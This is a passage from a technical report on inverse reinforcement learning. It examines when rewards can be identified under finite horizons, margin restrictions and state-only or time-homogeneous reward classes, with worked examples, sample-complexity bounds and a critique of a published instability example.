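| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

To go unnoticed, a bonus must have the same total on all three paths. The path that ends in B has one more visit to B and one fewer to C than the path that begins A, C, so B and C must have the same bonus. The path that alternates between A and B has one more visit to A, one more to B and two fewer to C than the path that begins A, C. Since B and C have the same bonus, A must have it too. Therefore, only a constant bonus goes unnoticed.

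Seven stages are more than necessary. At horizon 4, every path from A visits A exactly twice, so a bonus in A alone cannot be detected. At horizon 5, the path A, B, A, B, A visits A three times, while A, C, B, A, C visits it twice. Checking the remaining paths shows that horizon 5 is enough to identify the reward.

In the infinite-horizon problem, adding c to the reward in A and subtracting γc in B leaves the expert's policy unchanged. This ambiguity disappears with a finite horizon, because an agent that ends in B loses γc without reaching A to gain c. For example, without discounting and with λ = 1, an expert in A at the second-to-last stage moves to B half the time if the reward is 0 everywhere, but only about 27% of the time if the reward is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in C.

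### Graph conditions and periodic environments

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg, Shiragur and Ermon, 2021) had already analysed rewards that do not change over time, for entropy-regularised experts in deterministic environments with no terminal reward. According to Cao and colleagues, that paper used a property of the graph of possible moves called a T-covering, which is closely related to full access. The 2021 paper's rank test counts visits to state–action pairs instead of states.

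Corollary 1 of Cao and colleagues generalises one of Kim and colleagues' theorems to known terminal rewards. In a deterministic environment, a reward that does not change over time can be identified with some finite horizon if the agent can get from any state to any other and the lengths of all cycles (paths that end where they started) have no common factor above 1.

The corollary also gives two conditions on the start state, each with a sufficient horizon length. Suppose the agent can reach every state from the start within d moves. If it can also stay in the start state, any horizon of at least d + 1 is enough. If the start state instead has two cycles of coprime lengths R and R', a horizon of at least d + R·R' is enough. The three-state example has d = 1 and cycles of lengths 2 and 3 from A, so a horizon of at least 7 is enough.

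The proof takes a shortest path to each state and adds cycles at the start until all the paths have the same length. Using two cycles whose lengths have no common factor greater than 1 makes every sufficiently large path length possible, because repeating them can add any sufficiently large number of steps.

Corollary 2 extends these results to random transitions if the number of independent actions in every state equals the number of possible next states, the same condition as for state-only rewards. Weighted combinations of the actions, possibly with negative weights, can then reproduce the effect of moving to each next state with certainty.

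Periodic environments show why the cycle lengths matter. On the chessboard from the previous section, every move leads to a square of the other colour, so the starting square and the time determine which colour the agent is on. If we add a bonus to every white square, all plans from a given starting square collect the same total bonus, and no expert's behaviour changes under either model, however long the horizon is. In the proof of Theorem 3, Cao and colleagues add c to the rewards in one group of states and subtract c/γ in the next group, which also works, but the subtraction isn't necessary.

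If the agent can also stay in place, the problem does not arise. From a corner of the board, the farthest square is 14 moves away, so a horizon of 15 is enough to identify a reward that does not change over time.

Checking full action rank by listing every sequence of actions would be impractical, since 4 actions and 20 stages allow about a trillion of them. A system of linear equations does the same job. Let W_h(s) be the total bonus from stage h onward for an agent in state s, with W_{H+1} = 0. A bonus goes unnoticed if

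W_h(s) = κ(s) + γ · Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) · W_{h+1}(s')

for every action and for every state the agent can reach at stage h. In the case with 10 states, this gives at most 800 equations in 210 unknowns. Assuming full access, the reward is identified if the only solutions for κ are constant.

### A unique but unstable answer

Full action rank is a yes-or-no condition, so an environment can satisfy it and still be very sensitive to errors, as in Metelli and colleagues' counterexample. With two stages and no discount, playing a1 in s0 at stage 1 gives an expected 1.5 visits to s0 and 0.5 to s1. Playing a2 gives 1.5 + ε/4 and 0.5 − ε/4. The two pairs of counts are linearly independent whenever ε isn't zero, and the agent can be in either state at the last stage. By Theorem 4, the reward is therefore unique up to a constant.

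Suppose the true reward is 1/2 in s0 and −1/2 in s1 for both actions. At stage 1, the Q-value of a2 is ε/4 higher than that of a1, and the expert's choice probabilities determine this difference. Dividing it by the true effect of a2 on the chance of staying in s0, also ε/4, correctly gives a reward difference of 1 between the two states. If the estimated effect is −ε/4, the result is −1, so the inferred reward ranks the states in the wrong order, however small ε is.

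As with state-only rewards, a nominally unique answer may therefore be mostly estimation error when two actions have almost the same effects.

### Why an infinite horizon doesn't help

In the usual infinite-horizon problem, the reward, the transitions, the discount factor and the amount of time left never change, so the expert's policy is the same at every step. Observing the expert for longer makes the estimated action probabilities more accurate but adds no new equations, so the value function can still be chosen freely.

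Potential shaping explains the difference between finite and infinite horizons. If the potential φ(s) doesn't change over time, shaping a time-homogeneous reward gives another time-homogeneous reward. This is allowed over an infinite horizon. Over a finite horizon, the potential must be zero after the last stage to keep the terminal reward the same, so a potential that doesn't change over time must be zero everywhere. Potentials that vary over time are still allowed, but they usually make the reward vary too, with exceptions such as the bonus on white squares.

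If we see only its early stages, a long finite horizon is close to an infinite one. In the three-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose one reward is zero everywhere and another is 1 in A, −0.9 in B and 0 in C. For an expert in A, the only difference between them that can affect its choice is the penalty for ending in B, which no later reward offsets. With 50 stages left, this penalty is worth at most 0.9^50, or about 0.005. Theorem 4 still applies, but telling the two rewards apart from early choices alone would take a great deal of data, because most of the information is in the last few stages.

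A second expert with a different discount factor can replace the missing information about the end, because it weighs the future differently. Cao and colleagues tested this in a randomly generated environment with 10 states, 5 actions and a random reward. They first fitted a reward to one policy with a discount factor of 0.95, starting from six random guesses. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. After they added the policy of an expert with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.25, they consistently recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. They used the exact policies and transitions, so the experiment shows that the ambiguity disappears, but not how well the method works with limited data.

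### Misjudging the horizon

Much of the information comes from how the expert acts as the end approaches, so the observer needs to know when the expert expects the process to end. In the earlier two-state environment, action a always leads to state 1 and action b to state 2. Suppose the true reward is 0.405 higher in state 2 than in state 1, whichever action the expert plays. With λ = 1 and no discount, the expert plays b 60% of the time at every stage except the last, where it plays both actions equally often.

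Suppose the records stop one stage early, and the observer takes the last recorded stage to be the end. The expert then seems to play b 60% of the time at every stage, including the last, where the choice cannot affect future rewards. The observer concludes that b itself is worth 0.405 more than a, and that the two states are equally good. This reward fits all the recorded choices exactly, so the observer cannot tell from the data that it is wrong. If there are at least two recorded stages, it is also the only reward that does not change over time and fits the data, up to an additive constant. But it predicts the wrong behaviour if the two actions swap destinations, because it still favours b when the expert would play a 60% of the time.

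An observer who overestimates the horizon, by contrast, at least learns here that some assumption is wrong. If the observer has the complete records but believes that one more stage was to come, the frequency of b appears to drop to 50% too early. Because the expert behaves the same way in both states, a constant reward in this environment can change the frequencies only at the last stage, so no constant reward fits.

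An unknown terminal reward causes the same difficulty as an unknown horizon. Adding φ(s) to the terminal reward and shaping the time-homogeneous reward with the same φ leaves every choice unchanged, so all n numbers are free again. When records stop before the final stage, the value of the unrecorded stages acts as an unknown terminal reward.

For imitation, by contrast, assuming a shorter horizon than the true one can even help. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an exactly optimal expert whose discount factor γ₀ the learner does not know. The learner infers a reward using some discount factor γ̂, computes the best policy for that pair, and then loses some value relative to the expert under the true reward and γ₀. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, they bound this loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

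(2R_max / (1−γ̂)²) · √( log( n·|Π| / (2δ) ) / (2N) ) + R_max · (γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1−γ₀)(1−γ̂)).

Here N is the number of observed state–action pairs, and |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal for some reward in a chosen class when the discount factor is γ̂. The term with the square root measures overfitting and grows with γ̂, while the other term shrinks to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. With little data, an intermediate γ̂ may therefore work best. Xu and colleagues choose γ̂ by cross-validation in two standard IRL algorithms, and their results on four tasks agree with this prediction.

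The bound is loose. If γ₀ is 0.99 and γ̂ is 0.9, the term without the square root is already 90·R_max, and no policy can lose more than 100·R_max. The claim that |Π| grows with γ̂ also depends on the reward class. If the class allows any action to have the highest immediate reward, |Π| doesn't grow, because every deterministic policy is optimal at every discount factor for the reward that gives its actions 0 and all others −1.

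The same construction shows that we can learn nothing about the horizon of an exactly optimal expert with a constant deterministic policy unless we restrict how the reward depends on actions. With γ̂ = 0, the learner can explain any such expert by rewarding exactly the actions the expert takes. This reward, like the log-probability reward discussed earlier, only restates the policy.

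## Rewards that must leave a margin

A margin assumption can be used in two ways. Some methods choose, from all the rewards that fit an exactly optimal expert, the one with the largest margin. This always produces a reward, though it may be useless. Another approach is to fix a margin β in advance and discard every reward that falls short of it. Unlike the state-only and time-homogeneous restrictions, this can rule out every reward that fits the expert.

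### Picking the reward with the largest margin

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the case where the whole policy is known and the reward is a table with one number per state. With the transition tables P_E and P_a from the state-only condition, let G(s,a) be the entry for state s in

(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)^(-1) R.

This is the gap between the Q-values of the expert's action and a, divided by γ. The expert is optimal if no G(s,a) is negative. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's linear programme as

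maximise Σ_s min_a G(s,a) − c · Σ_s |R(s)|,

subject to G(s,a) ≥ 0 for all s and a, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max.

The minimum is over the actions the expert does not take, so the programme adds up, across states, how much better the expert's action is than the next-best one. The term with c is an L1 penalty, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. According to The Gradient, a larger c gives a simpler reward.

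In the infinite-horizon version of the two-outcome example, with γ = 0.9 and a 0.55 chance of s+ under a1, the gap at the start is 0.5 · (R(s+) − R(s−)). With R_max = 1, the programme returns the outcome reward for any c below 0.5 and the zero reward for any c above 0.5. If the estimated chance is 0.45, the programme returns the reversed outcome reward instead of the outcome reward, so picking a single reward does not remove the instability of state-only rewards.

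The bound R_max matters because doubling a reward doubles every gap. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add the condition R(s) ≤ R_max because the reward is otherwise unbounded. An upper limit alone isn't enough, because lowering R(s−) widens the gap as much as raising R(s+) does. For c below 0.5, the programme would therefore push R(s−) towards minus infinity.

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) requires a larger margin over policies that differ more from the expert's. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as slope or vegetation on a map. A loss function measures how far another policy departs from the expert's, for example by counting the states it visits that the expert doesn't. The expert's policy should earn more reward than every alternative, by at least that alternative's loss.

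The method allows violations at a price. With a single feature and a single demonstration, its simplest form is

minimise ½w² + Cζ, subject to w · f(expert) + ζ ≥ w · f(other) + loss(other) for every policy.

Here w is the feature's weight, f is a policy's expected total of the feature, ζ is the violation, and C sets how heavily the violation is penalized. Keeping w small, like R_max, stops the method from meeting the margin by inflating the reward. The problem always has a solution, because setting w to zero and accepting a large enough violation satisfies the constraints.

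Suppose the feature in the two-stage version of the two-outcome example is 1 in s+ and −1 in s−, and a2 has a loss of 1. The feature total is 0.1 for a1 and 0 for a2, so meeting the full margin would require w = 10. With C = 10, the method gives w = 1, which falls short of the margin by 0.9. If the estimated chance of s+ under a1 is 0.45, the method gives w = −1.

But if the two actions are almost identical, with a true chance of 0.501 and an estimate of 0.499, the weight only moves from 0.02 to −0.02. The linear programme would jump from one extreme to the other here. The soft margin stays stable because it returns almost no reward when the expert's choice makes almost no difference.

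Ratliff and colleagues developed the method for outdoor robots. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the best route under the current reward plus the loss, compares the states on that route with those the expert visited, and adjusts the weights. It can use any fast planner to find the route. They trained it on two demonstrations in the same part of a map, one that kept to the road and one that suggested the expert wanted to stay hidden. The learned rewards led to clearly different routes in a separate part of the map. This demonstrates imitation on new terrain, but the routes were compared only visually.

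### Requiring a margin

When the margin is a requirement, the value of β matters only if the reward is bounded. Without a bound, any reward that makes the expert strictly better everywhere can be scaled up to meet any β, so margins of 0.5 and 500 would exclude the same experts. From here on, rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the horizon is finite, unless stated otherwise.

The margin defined at the start is strict, whereas a weak margin also allows exact ties. Under a weak margin with β = 0.5, a reward may make an alternative 0.6 worse or not worse at all, but not 0.3 worse. The average of two permitted rewards can therefore be forbidden, which makes the set awkward to search. For a deterministic expert, the strict margin is a list of linear inequalities.

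If the reward may depend on the action, a strict margin of up to 2 is always possible. The reward can be set to 1 for the expert's action in every state and at every stage, and to −1 for every other action. An agent that follows the expert then earns 1 at each remaining stage, whichever states it reaches. Deviating once, in any state or stage, and then following the expert again lowers its total reward by exactly 2, whatever the transition probabilities.

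At the last stage there is no future reward, so the gap is the difference between two immediate rewards, which is at most 2. A uniform strict margin is therefore possible if and only if β is at most 2.

At β = 2, the largest possible margin, the reward is unique, but it only restates the expert's policy. At the last stage, the expert's action must have reward 1 and every other action −1. The expert's value at that stage is then 1 in every state, so the choice of action one stage earlier doesn't affect future value. The same argument therefore fixes the rewards at that earlier stage, and so on back to stage 1.

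Below 2, a uniform strict margin is also stable, as long as the estimated policy is right. Suppose an error in the transitions changes each gap by at most e. A reward with a margin of β in the true environment then has a margin of at least β − e in the estimated one. To repair it, mix in a share t of the reward that gives 1 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others. The new margin is at least

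(1−t)(β − e) + 2t,

which reaches β when t = e/(2 − β + e). No entry of the reward changes by more than 2t. For β = 1 and e = 0.02, that is less than 0.04. The repair gets more expensive as β approaches 2, because there is less room to spare.

None of this carries over to an entropy-regularised expert. Such an expert plays every action, so a condition on the actions it never plays excludes nothing. If λ is known, requiring a gap between its most frequent action and the others excludes either every reward that fits or none, because the observed frequencies already fix that gap at λ times the logarithm of their ratio. With λ = 0.1, an expert who plays a1 73% of the time has a gap of 0.1 under every reward that fits, so a required gap of 0.2 would rule out all of them and a required gap of 0.05 would rule out none. If λ is unknown, the requirement restricts λ instead, and a gap of at least 0.2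 at these frequencies means that λ is at least 0.2.

### Metelli and colleagues' margin example

Metelli and colleagues present margin rewards as their third example of an unstable restriction. They allow a different margin β_h at each stage and define the restricted set by

A_h(s,a) = 0 or A_h(s,a) ≤ −β_h, for every s, a and h.

This is a weak margin. The environment is the two-outcome example with horizon H, where a1 leads to s+ with true probability 1/2 + ε and estimated probability 1/2 − ε. Action a2 leads there with probability 1/2, and the expert always plays a1. The reward is 1 in s+ and −1 in s− at every later stage. Metelli and colleagues state that the first-stage gap is

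β_1 = 2 + 2ε(H−1),

and that for H ≥ 1 + 1/ε, when β_1 is at least 4, no reward in the estimated environment meets this margin.

The claim is false as printed. The zero reward makes every advantage zero, which the definition allows, so the restricted set is never empty. The claim is still false if the margin is read as strict. In the estimated environment, a2 is more likely than a1 to reach s+, so a1 is more likely to reach s−. Reversing the later rewards, to −1 in s+ and 1 in s−, therefore gives a1 the same advantage as before. With first-stage rewards of 1 for a1 and −1 for a2, the gap is again 2 + 2ε(H−1), exactly the required margin.

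The proof in the appendix reaches its conclusion by changing the problem. The statement of the example sets both first-stage rewards to 0, which would make the gap only 2ε(H−1). The proof uses 1 for a1 and −1 for a2, which supplies the missing 2. It then gives a1 a probability of 1/2 of reaching s+ in the estimated environment, instead of 1/2 − ε. The later rewards now cancel, and all that remains is

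r_1(s0,a1) − r_1(s0,a2) ≥ β_1.

No bounded reward satisfies this if β_1 is above 2. The proof gives this condition as β_1 ≥ 2, but a margin of exactly 2 is still possible. The proof also requires the gap to be at least β_1 and leaves out the option of a tie. So it is sound for a strict first-stage margin and an estimate of exactly 1/2, neither of which matches the example as stated. The preprint by Metelli and colleagues contains the same statement and proof.

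The long horizon causes a separate problem. The estimation error ρ in their stability theorem includes a factor for the number of stages left, so here it is at least 4εH. If H ≥ 1 + 1/ε, this is more than 4, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything. For H = 1 + 1/ε, even the unrestricted feasible sets are at a distance of 1, the largest possible. This distance is reached with a reward of −1 for a1 and 1 for a2 at the start, and the usual 1 in s+ and −1 in s− later. The two actions tie in the true environment, but a1 is worse by 4 in the estimated one, and the smallest repair changes these rewards by 1. An example with such a long horizon therefore can't show that the margin causes the large distance.

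Two stages are enough to show this. The largest first-stage gap in the true environment is then 2 + 2ε. With a strict first-stage margin of exactly this size, an estimate of 1/2 leaves no feasible reward. An estimate of 1/2 − ε leaves only rewards that assign the expert's action −1 in s+ and 1 in s−, whereas those in the true set assign it 1 and −1. The distance between the two sets is 2, however small ε is. Metelli and colleagues are right that a margin can make the feasible set unstable, but this happens only when the margin is close to the largest that the environment allows.

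### A margin that a small error makes impossible

A clearer case has 11 stages and a true probability of 0.55 that a1 leads to s+. The first-stage rewards can contribute at most 2 to the gap at the start. After that the agent spends 10 stages in s+ or s−, where the rewards can differ by 2 per stage, and a1 raises the chance of the better outcome by 0.05. The largest achievable gap is

2 + 0.05 · 10 · 2 = 3.

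Now suppose the estimate is 0.525. The largest gap is then 2 + 0.025 · 20 = 2.5. If we require a strict margin of 2.8 at the start and none elsewhere, some rewards meet this requirement in the true environment, but none do in the estimated one.

| Estimated chance of s+ under a1 | Largest first-stage gap | Rewards with a strict margin of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3 | Only rewards that strongly favour s+ |
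| 0.525 | 2.5 | None |
| 0.50 | 2 | None |
| 0.475 | 2.5 | None |
| 0.45 | 3 | Only rewards that strongly favour s− |

Without the margin, the same error from 0.55 to 0.525 moves the feasible set by a Hausdorff distance of only 0.25. With the strict margin, that distance is undefined, because Metelli and colleagues define it only for non-empty sets.

With a weak margin of 2.8, the estimated set is not empty, but it contains only rewards under which a1 and a2 tie at the start. The true set also contains the reward with a gap of 3, which is at distance 1 from the nearest reward that produces a tie. A solver would return a reward that makes the expert indifferent between the two actions, without warning that no reward in the estimated set has a gap of at least 2.8.

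The set of rewards is empty whenever the estimate lies strictly between 0.46 and 0.54. If a2's probabilities are known, this happens about a third of the time with 400 observations of a1 and about 2% of the time with 10,000. More data helps because the required margin, 2.8, is below the true limit of 3. If the required margin were exactly 3, the set would be empty for about half of all estimates, no matter how large the sample.

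Requiring a margin at later stages also reduces the largest margin possible at the first stage. For s− to be a bad outcome, the expert's action must earn little there, which leaves no room for the other action to earn less. If a strict margin of b is also required in s+ and s− at all later stages, the expert's action must earn at least −1 + b in s−, so the two outcomes can differ by at most 2 − b per stage. The largest possible gap at the first stage then falls from 3 to 3 − 0.5b. With b = 1, a first-stage margin of 2.8 is impossible in the true environment.

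Most of the gap in this example comes from rewarding the expert directly for playing a1. State-only rewards can't do that, so their maximum margins are much smaller.

### A margin as an assumption about the environment

Komanduru and Honorio use a margin for state-only rewards to solve a problem from the state-only section. There, an estimate had to be accurate relative to the difference between the actions, which nobody knows in advance. Their assumption, "β-strict separability", puts a lower limit on that difference. It requires some state-only reward R* with

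Σ_s |R*(s)| = 1 and G(s,a) ≥ β > 0

for every state s and every action a that the expert does not take. The setting is an infinite horizon with a discount factor γ, and the expert plays a single known action in each state. The condition on the sum of the absolute rewards takes the place of a bound on each reward.

This is a strong assumption. The infinite-horizon version of the two-outcome example does not satisfy it, because both actions have the same effect in s+ and in s−. Neither does any environment with an absorbing state, or with an action such as whistling that does not affect where the agent goes next. The assumption concerns the environment and the expert's policy together, since it requires only that some reward with a margin exists, which need not be the expert's actual reward.

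Komanduru and Honorio motivate the assumption geometrically. For each state and alternative action, the gap G(s,a) is a weighted sum of the state rewards, and they treat the weights as a point in n-dimensional space. A reward fits if all these points lie on one side of a plane through the origin. They distinguish problems where only the zero reward fits, problems where nonzero rewards fit but always leave a tie, and problems where some reward makes the expert strictly optimal.

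Constant rewards always fit, so the zero reward is never the only one that does. In some cases only constant rewards fit, as with the expert who always walks between the kitchen and the study. Komanduru and Honorio's point about ties still holds. If every non-constant reward leaves a tie, a small estimation error may eliminate all such rewards or make the expert look strictly optimal, and no finite sample is enough to tell which is right.

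If the problem is strictly separable, they propose to solve

minimise Σ_s |R(s)|, subject to Ĝ(s,a) ≥ 1 for every s and a,

where Ĝ is the gap computed from the estimated transitions. This is a form of support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin. Fixing the gap at 1 and making the reward as small as possible amounts to finding the largest gap for a reward of a given size.

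Keeping the reward small also limits the effect of estimation errors. Let η be the largest error in any of the weights that make up the gaps. For a reward whose absolute values sum to 1, each gap is then off by at most η. The reward R* therefore has estimated gaps of at least β − η, and dividing it by β − η makes them at least 1. So the solution R̂ has a total size of at most 1/(β−η), and its true gaps are at least

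1 − η/(β−η).

This is nonnegative when η is at most β/2. R̂ then makes the expert optimal in the true environment, even though the programme uses only the estimate.

The remaining step is to find how many samples make η this small. Suppose each row of transition probabilities has at most d non-zero entries, and the agent reaches every state from the start in one step with probability at least α. Komanduru and Honorio prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

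m ≥ 64/(αβ²) · ( ((d−1)γ + 1)/(1−γ)² )² · log(4nk/δ)

samples, where n is the number of states and k the number of actions. They summarise this as an order of d² · log(nk)/β². In an earlier version of the paper, Komanduru and Honorio gave n² · log(nk), which corresponds to d = n.

Both summaries leave out α, which also depends on the number of states. The probabilities of reaching the n states in one step add up to 1, so α is at most 1/n, and the bound grows by at least another factor of n.

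The bound is also very loose. In an example with two states and two actions, a and b, action b leads to state 2 with probability 0.55 from either state, and action a does so with probability 0.5. If the expert always plays b, the largest possible β is 0.05. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about ten billion samples. But the method only needs the estimated probability of reaching state 2 to be higher for b than for a in both states. About 3,000 samples, spread evenly over states and actions, achieve this with 95% probability.

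In practice β is unknown, but one can check the answer after solving the programme. The true gaps of R̂ are at least 1 − η · Σ_s |R̂(s)|, so if Σ_s |R̂(s)| is below 1/η, the expert is optimal for R̂ in the true environment, with the same probability that the bound on η holds. A very large R̂ suggests that the estimated gaps are small relative to the possible error.

Komanduru and Honorio tested the support vector method on randomly generated, strictly separable problems, 30 with five states and five actions and 30 with seven of each. The discount factor was 0.1 and β was about 0.0032. They counted a trial as a success if the reward computed from estimated transitions made the expert's policy optimal under the true transitions. The method reached almost 100% success with enough samples. Ng and Russell's linear programme had a much lower success rate in both settings, as did a multiplicative-weights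 method, Bayesian IRL and Gaussian process IRL in the larger one.

One likely reason for the linear programme's failures is that it maximises the sum of the gaps. Its solution can have a gap of zero in one state in exchange for larger gaps elsewhere, and a tiny error can then make the zero gap negative. The support vector method requires a positive gap in every state.

The comparison favours the new method, though. Success meant exact optimality in every state, which the new method aims for, whereas some of the others assume an expert who makes noisy choices. A discount factor of 0.1 also makes the problem unusually easy, because errors in the transitions hardly accumulate. With five states, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.9 would make the theorem's sample requirement about 70,000 times larger for the same β.

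Success in this sense is also weak evidence of the expert's motives. The theorem guarantees a reward that makes the expert strictly or weakly optimal where it was observed. In the two-state example, rewards of 0 in state 1 and 20 in state 2 solve the programme, and so do rewards of −20 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. These solutions differ only by a constant, but in larger environments the method may return a reward quite unlike the expert's own.

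### How many samples any method needs

Komanduru and Honorio (2021) prove in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every method with the same goal needs on the order of n log n samples for some strictly separable problems with n states, even if there are only two actions.

The construction is a family of problems that are hard to tell apart but need different rewards. From any state, the expert's action a1 leads to each of the n states with probability 1/n. The problems differ only in the transitions of a2. Every reward function in the construction sums to zero over the states, so the expected next reward under a1 is zero. The expert is then optimal exactly when the expected next reward under a2 is at most zero in every state.

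With three states, the rewards whose values add up to zero form a plane, and their directions form a circle. Komanduru and Honorio's construction divides the circle into arcs and builds one problem for each arc, choosing a2's transitions so that a1 is optimal only for rewards pointing into that arc. The reward in the middle of the arc leaves a margin. With more states, the circle becomes a sphere. The construction places points on it so that any two are at least a certain angle apart, joins neighbouring points into flat faces, and uses one face for each problem. A larger β requires a larger angle, so the construction yields fewer problems.

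A method that finds a suitable reward with a margin also identifies the problem, because that reward would fail in all the others. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that reliably picking out one of M equally likely problems requires an amount of information that grows with log M. Here the transitions of a2 are so similar across problems that each sample carries little information. Combining this with a count of the faces gives the bound of n log n.

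If transitions can lead to any state, then d = n and α is at most 1/n, so the 2019 guarantee grows at least as fast as n³ log n for two actions and a fixed β. That leaves a wide gap between what is known to be sufficient and what is known to be necessary. The comparison is rough, because the largest β that a problem allows may depend on n.

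## Combined restrictions and a test for emptiness and instability

A margin excludes constant rewards, and a state-only class excludes rewards that merely encode the expert's actions. Requiring both can leave no rewards, even when each restriction alone leaves many. If the expert is exactly optimal and plays a single action in each state and stage, solving a linear programme determines whether this happens. The solution also gives a bound on how far an estimation error can move the restricted feasible set.

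### Restrictions that conflict

A strict margin of up to 2 is possible in every environment if rewards may depend on the action, and constant state-only rewards are always feasible without a margin. No reward satisfies both restrictions if the margin applies to a state where the expert's action and another action have the same transition probabilities, because the two actions tie under every state-only reward. In a finite-horizon problem without a terminal reward, the same happens if the margin applies to the last stage, where all actions tie.

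One can limit the margin to choices where a state-only reward makes a difference, but it may still be too large. Take the two-outcome example with 11 stages and a 0.55 chance of s+ under a1. A state-only reward can produce a gap at the first stage of at most

0.05 · 10 · 2 = 1.

With action-dependent rewards, the limit was 3. If the estimated chance is 0.53, the limit for state-only rewards falls to 0.03 · 10 · 2 = 0.6. Some state-only reward can therefore achieve a first-stage margin of 0.8 in the true environment, but none can in the estimated one. Action-dependent rewards could achieve this margin whatever the estimate.

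The time-homogeneity and margin assumptions can also conflict. For the one-state expert who switches from a1 to a2, no time-homogeneous reward gives a positive margin.

The state-only and time-homogeneous assumptions can conflict even without a margin assumption. Suppose an expert starts in a hall and can go to the kitchen or the study. From either room it can stay or go to the other, but it can't return to the hall. The process lasts three stages. The expert goes to the kitchen first, and from either room it then chooses the study.

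A state-only reward that varies over time explains this if the kitchen is better at stage 2 and the study is better at stage 3. So does a time-homogeneous reward that gives 1 for the expert's action in each place and −1 for the other. Each can produce a gap of 2 at both of the first two stages. But if the reward must be both state-only and time-homogeneous, the first choice requires the kitchen to be at least as good as the study, and the second requires the opposite. The two rooms must then have equal rewards, so the expert is indifferent.

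If the expert is entropy-regularised, the same combination can leave no reward that fits. Suppose λ is 1 and the expert chooses the kitchen 60% of the time at stage 1, the study 60% of the time at stage 2, and each room half the time at stage 3. A state-only reward fits if the kitchen is worth about 0.405 more than the study at stage 2 and the study about 0.405 more than the kitchen at stage 3. A time-homogeneous reward also fits if the study is always worth about 0.405 more and choosing the kitchen from the hall earns an extra 0.81. No reward that meets both restrictions fits, because the kitchen would have to be worth more than the study at stage 2 and less at stage 3, and a time-homogeneous reward can't change between stages.

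### The largest achievable gap

To detect such conflicts when the expert is exactly optimal, we can look for the reward with the largest margin. Call a state, a stage and an action that the expert doesn't take there a comparison. The gap of a comparison is −A_h(s,a), the amount by which the alternative is worse. The largest achievable gap, g, is the solution of

maximise t, subject to
−A_h(s,a) ≥ t for every comparison where we demand the margin,
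−A_h(s,a) ≥ 0 for every other comparison,
−1 ≤ r_h(s,a) ≤ 1 for every s, a and h, with r in the reward class.

This is a linear programme because the expert's policy is fixed, which makes every advantage a linear function of the reward. The state-only and time-homogeneous restrictions are linear equations, so the programme can include them directly. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 stages, a state-only reward gives a programme with 401 unknowns (200 rewards, 200 values and t) and 600 comparisons, which is small for an ordinary solver.

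A strict margin β is possible exactly when β ≤ g. If the class contains constant rewards, g is never negative. If g is zero, every compatible reward leaves a tie somewhere the margin applies. If g is positive and we require the margin everywhere, a lemma by Lindner and colleagues implies that the reward that attains g makes the expert's policy the only optimal one.

This programme maximises the smallest gap, whereas Ng and Russell's maximises the sum of the gaps. In this respect g is closer to the β in Komanduru and Honorio's strict separability, except that they fix the total size of the reward instead of bounding each entry. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) computes β for randomly generated problems by finding the smallest reward with gaps of at least 1 and taking the reciprocal of its size. In its experiments, problems with a smaller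 β needed noticeably more samples.

Some reward classes do not contain the non-zero constants, such as the class of rewards linear in known features when no combination of the features is constant. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves that if no hyperplane separates certain pairs of feature sets at any stage, only the zero reward fits. The restricted feasible set is then useless, though not empty, and g is zero.

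### A bound on the effect of estimation errors

Metelli and colleagues give one example of instability for each restriction but treat general conditions for stability as beyond the scope of their paper. This report derives the following condition using g and a mixing argument like the earlier one for margins below 2.

Consider a convex reward class, meaning that any weighted average of two rewards in the class is also in the class. The state-only and time-homogeneous classes are both convex. We require a strict margin β in every comparison, except those that are ties for every reward in the class in both the true and the estimated environment. Setting β to zero gives the ordinary restricted feasible set. Let κ be the largest change that estimation error causes in any gap, over all rewards in the class.

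Suppose g is larger than β in the true environment, and let r* be a reward that attains it. Take any reward r in the true set and replace it with (1−t)r + t·r*. In the estimated environment, all gaps of this mixture are at least

(1−t)β + t·g − κ,

which equals β when t = κ/(g−β). The mixture therefore belongs to the estimated set, provided t is at most 1. Two rewards between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so the replacement changes no entry by more than 2t.

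In the other direction, a reward in the estimated set has gaps of at least β − κ in the true environment. Mixing in a share κ/(g−β+κ) of r* restores the margin, and this share is smaller than before. So if κ ≤ g − β,

Hausdorff distance ≤ 2κ / (g − β).

The argument works equally well with the two environments swapped, so g can be computed from the estimated transitions. One then needs only an upper limit on κ. If the absolute errors in each row of transition probabilities add up to at most η, then κ is at most H(H−1)η. (An error changes both the next state and the expert's later value, which is why the square of the horizon appears.)

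In Metelli and colleagues' state-only example, the probability of s+ under a1 is 1/2 + ε/4 and the estimate is 1/2 − ε/4, so g is ε/2. The error changes the gap of the outcome reward from ε/2 to −ε/2, so κ is ε. Because κ is twice g however small ε is, the bound gives no guarantee. In their time-homogeneous example, g is ε/4 and κ is again ε. The errors in both examples are small in absolute terms but large compared with the effect of the expert's choice.

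If the reward may depend on the action, g is always 2. In the state-only example, the bound then becomes ε, about twice the actual distance. Another explanation for why the unrestricted feasible set is stable is that, in every environment, some reward leaves a wide margin.

The 11-stage example shows how the required margin affects stability. With state-only rewards and a true chance of 0.55, g is 1, and an error of x in the estimate gives κ = 20x.

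| Required margin | Estimated chance of s+ | κ | Bound on the distance | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.545 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.545 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
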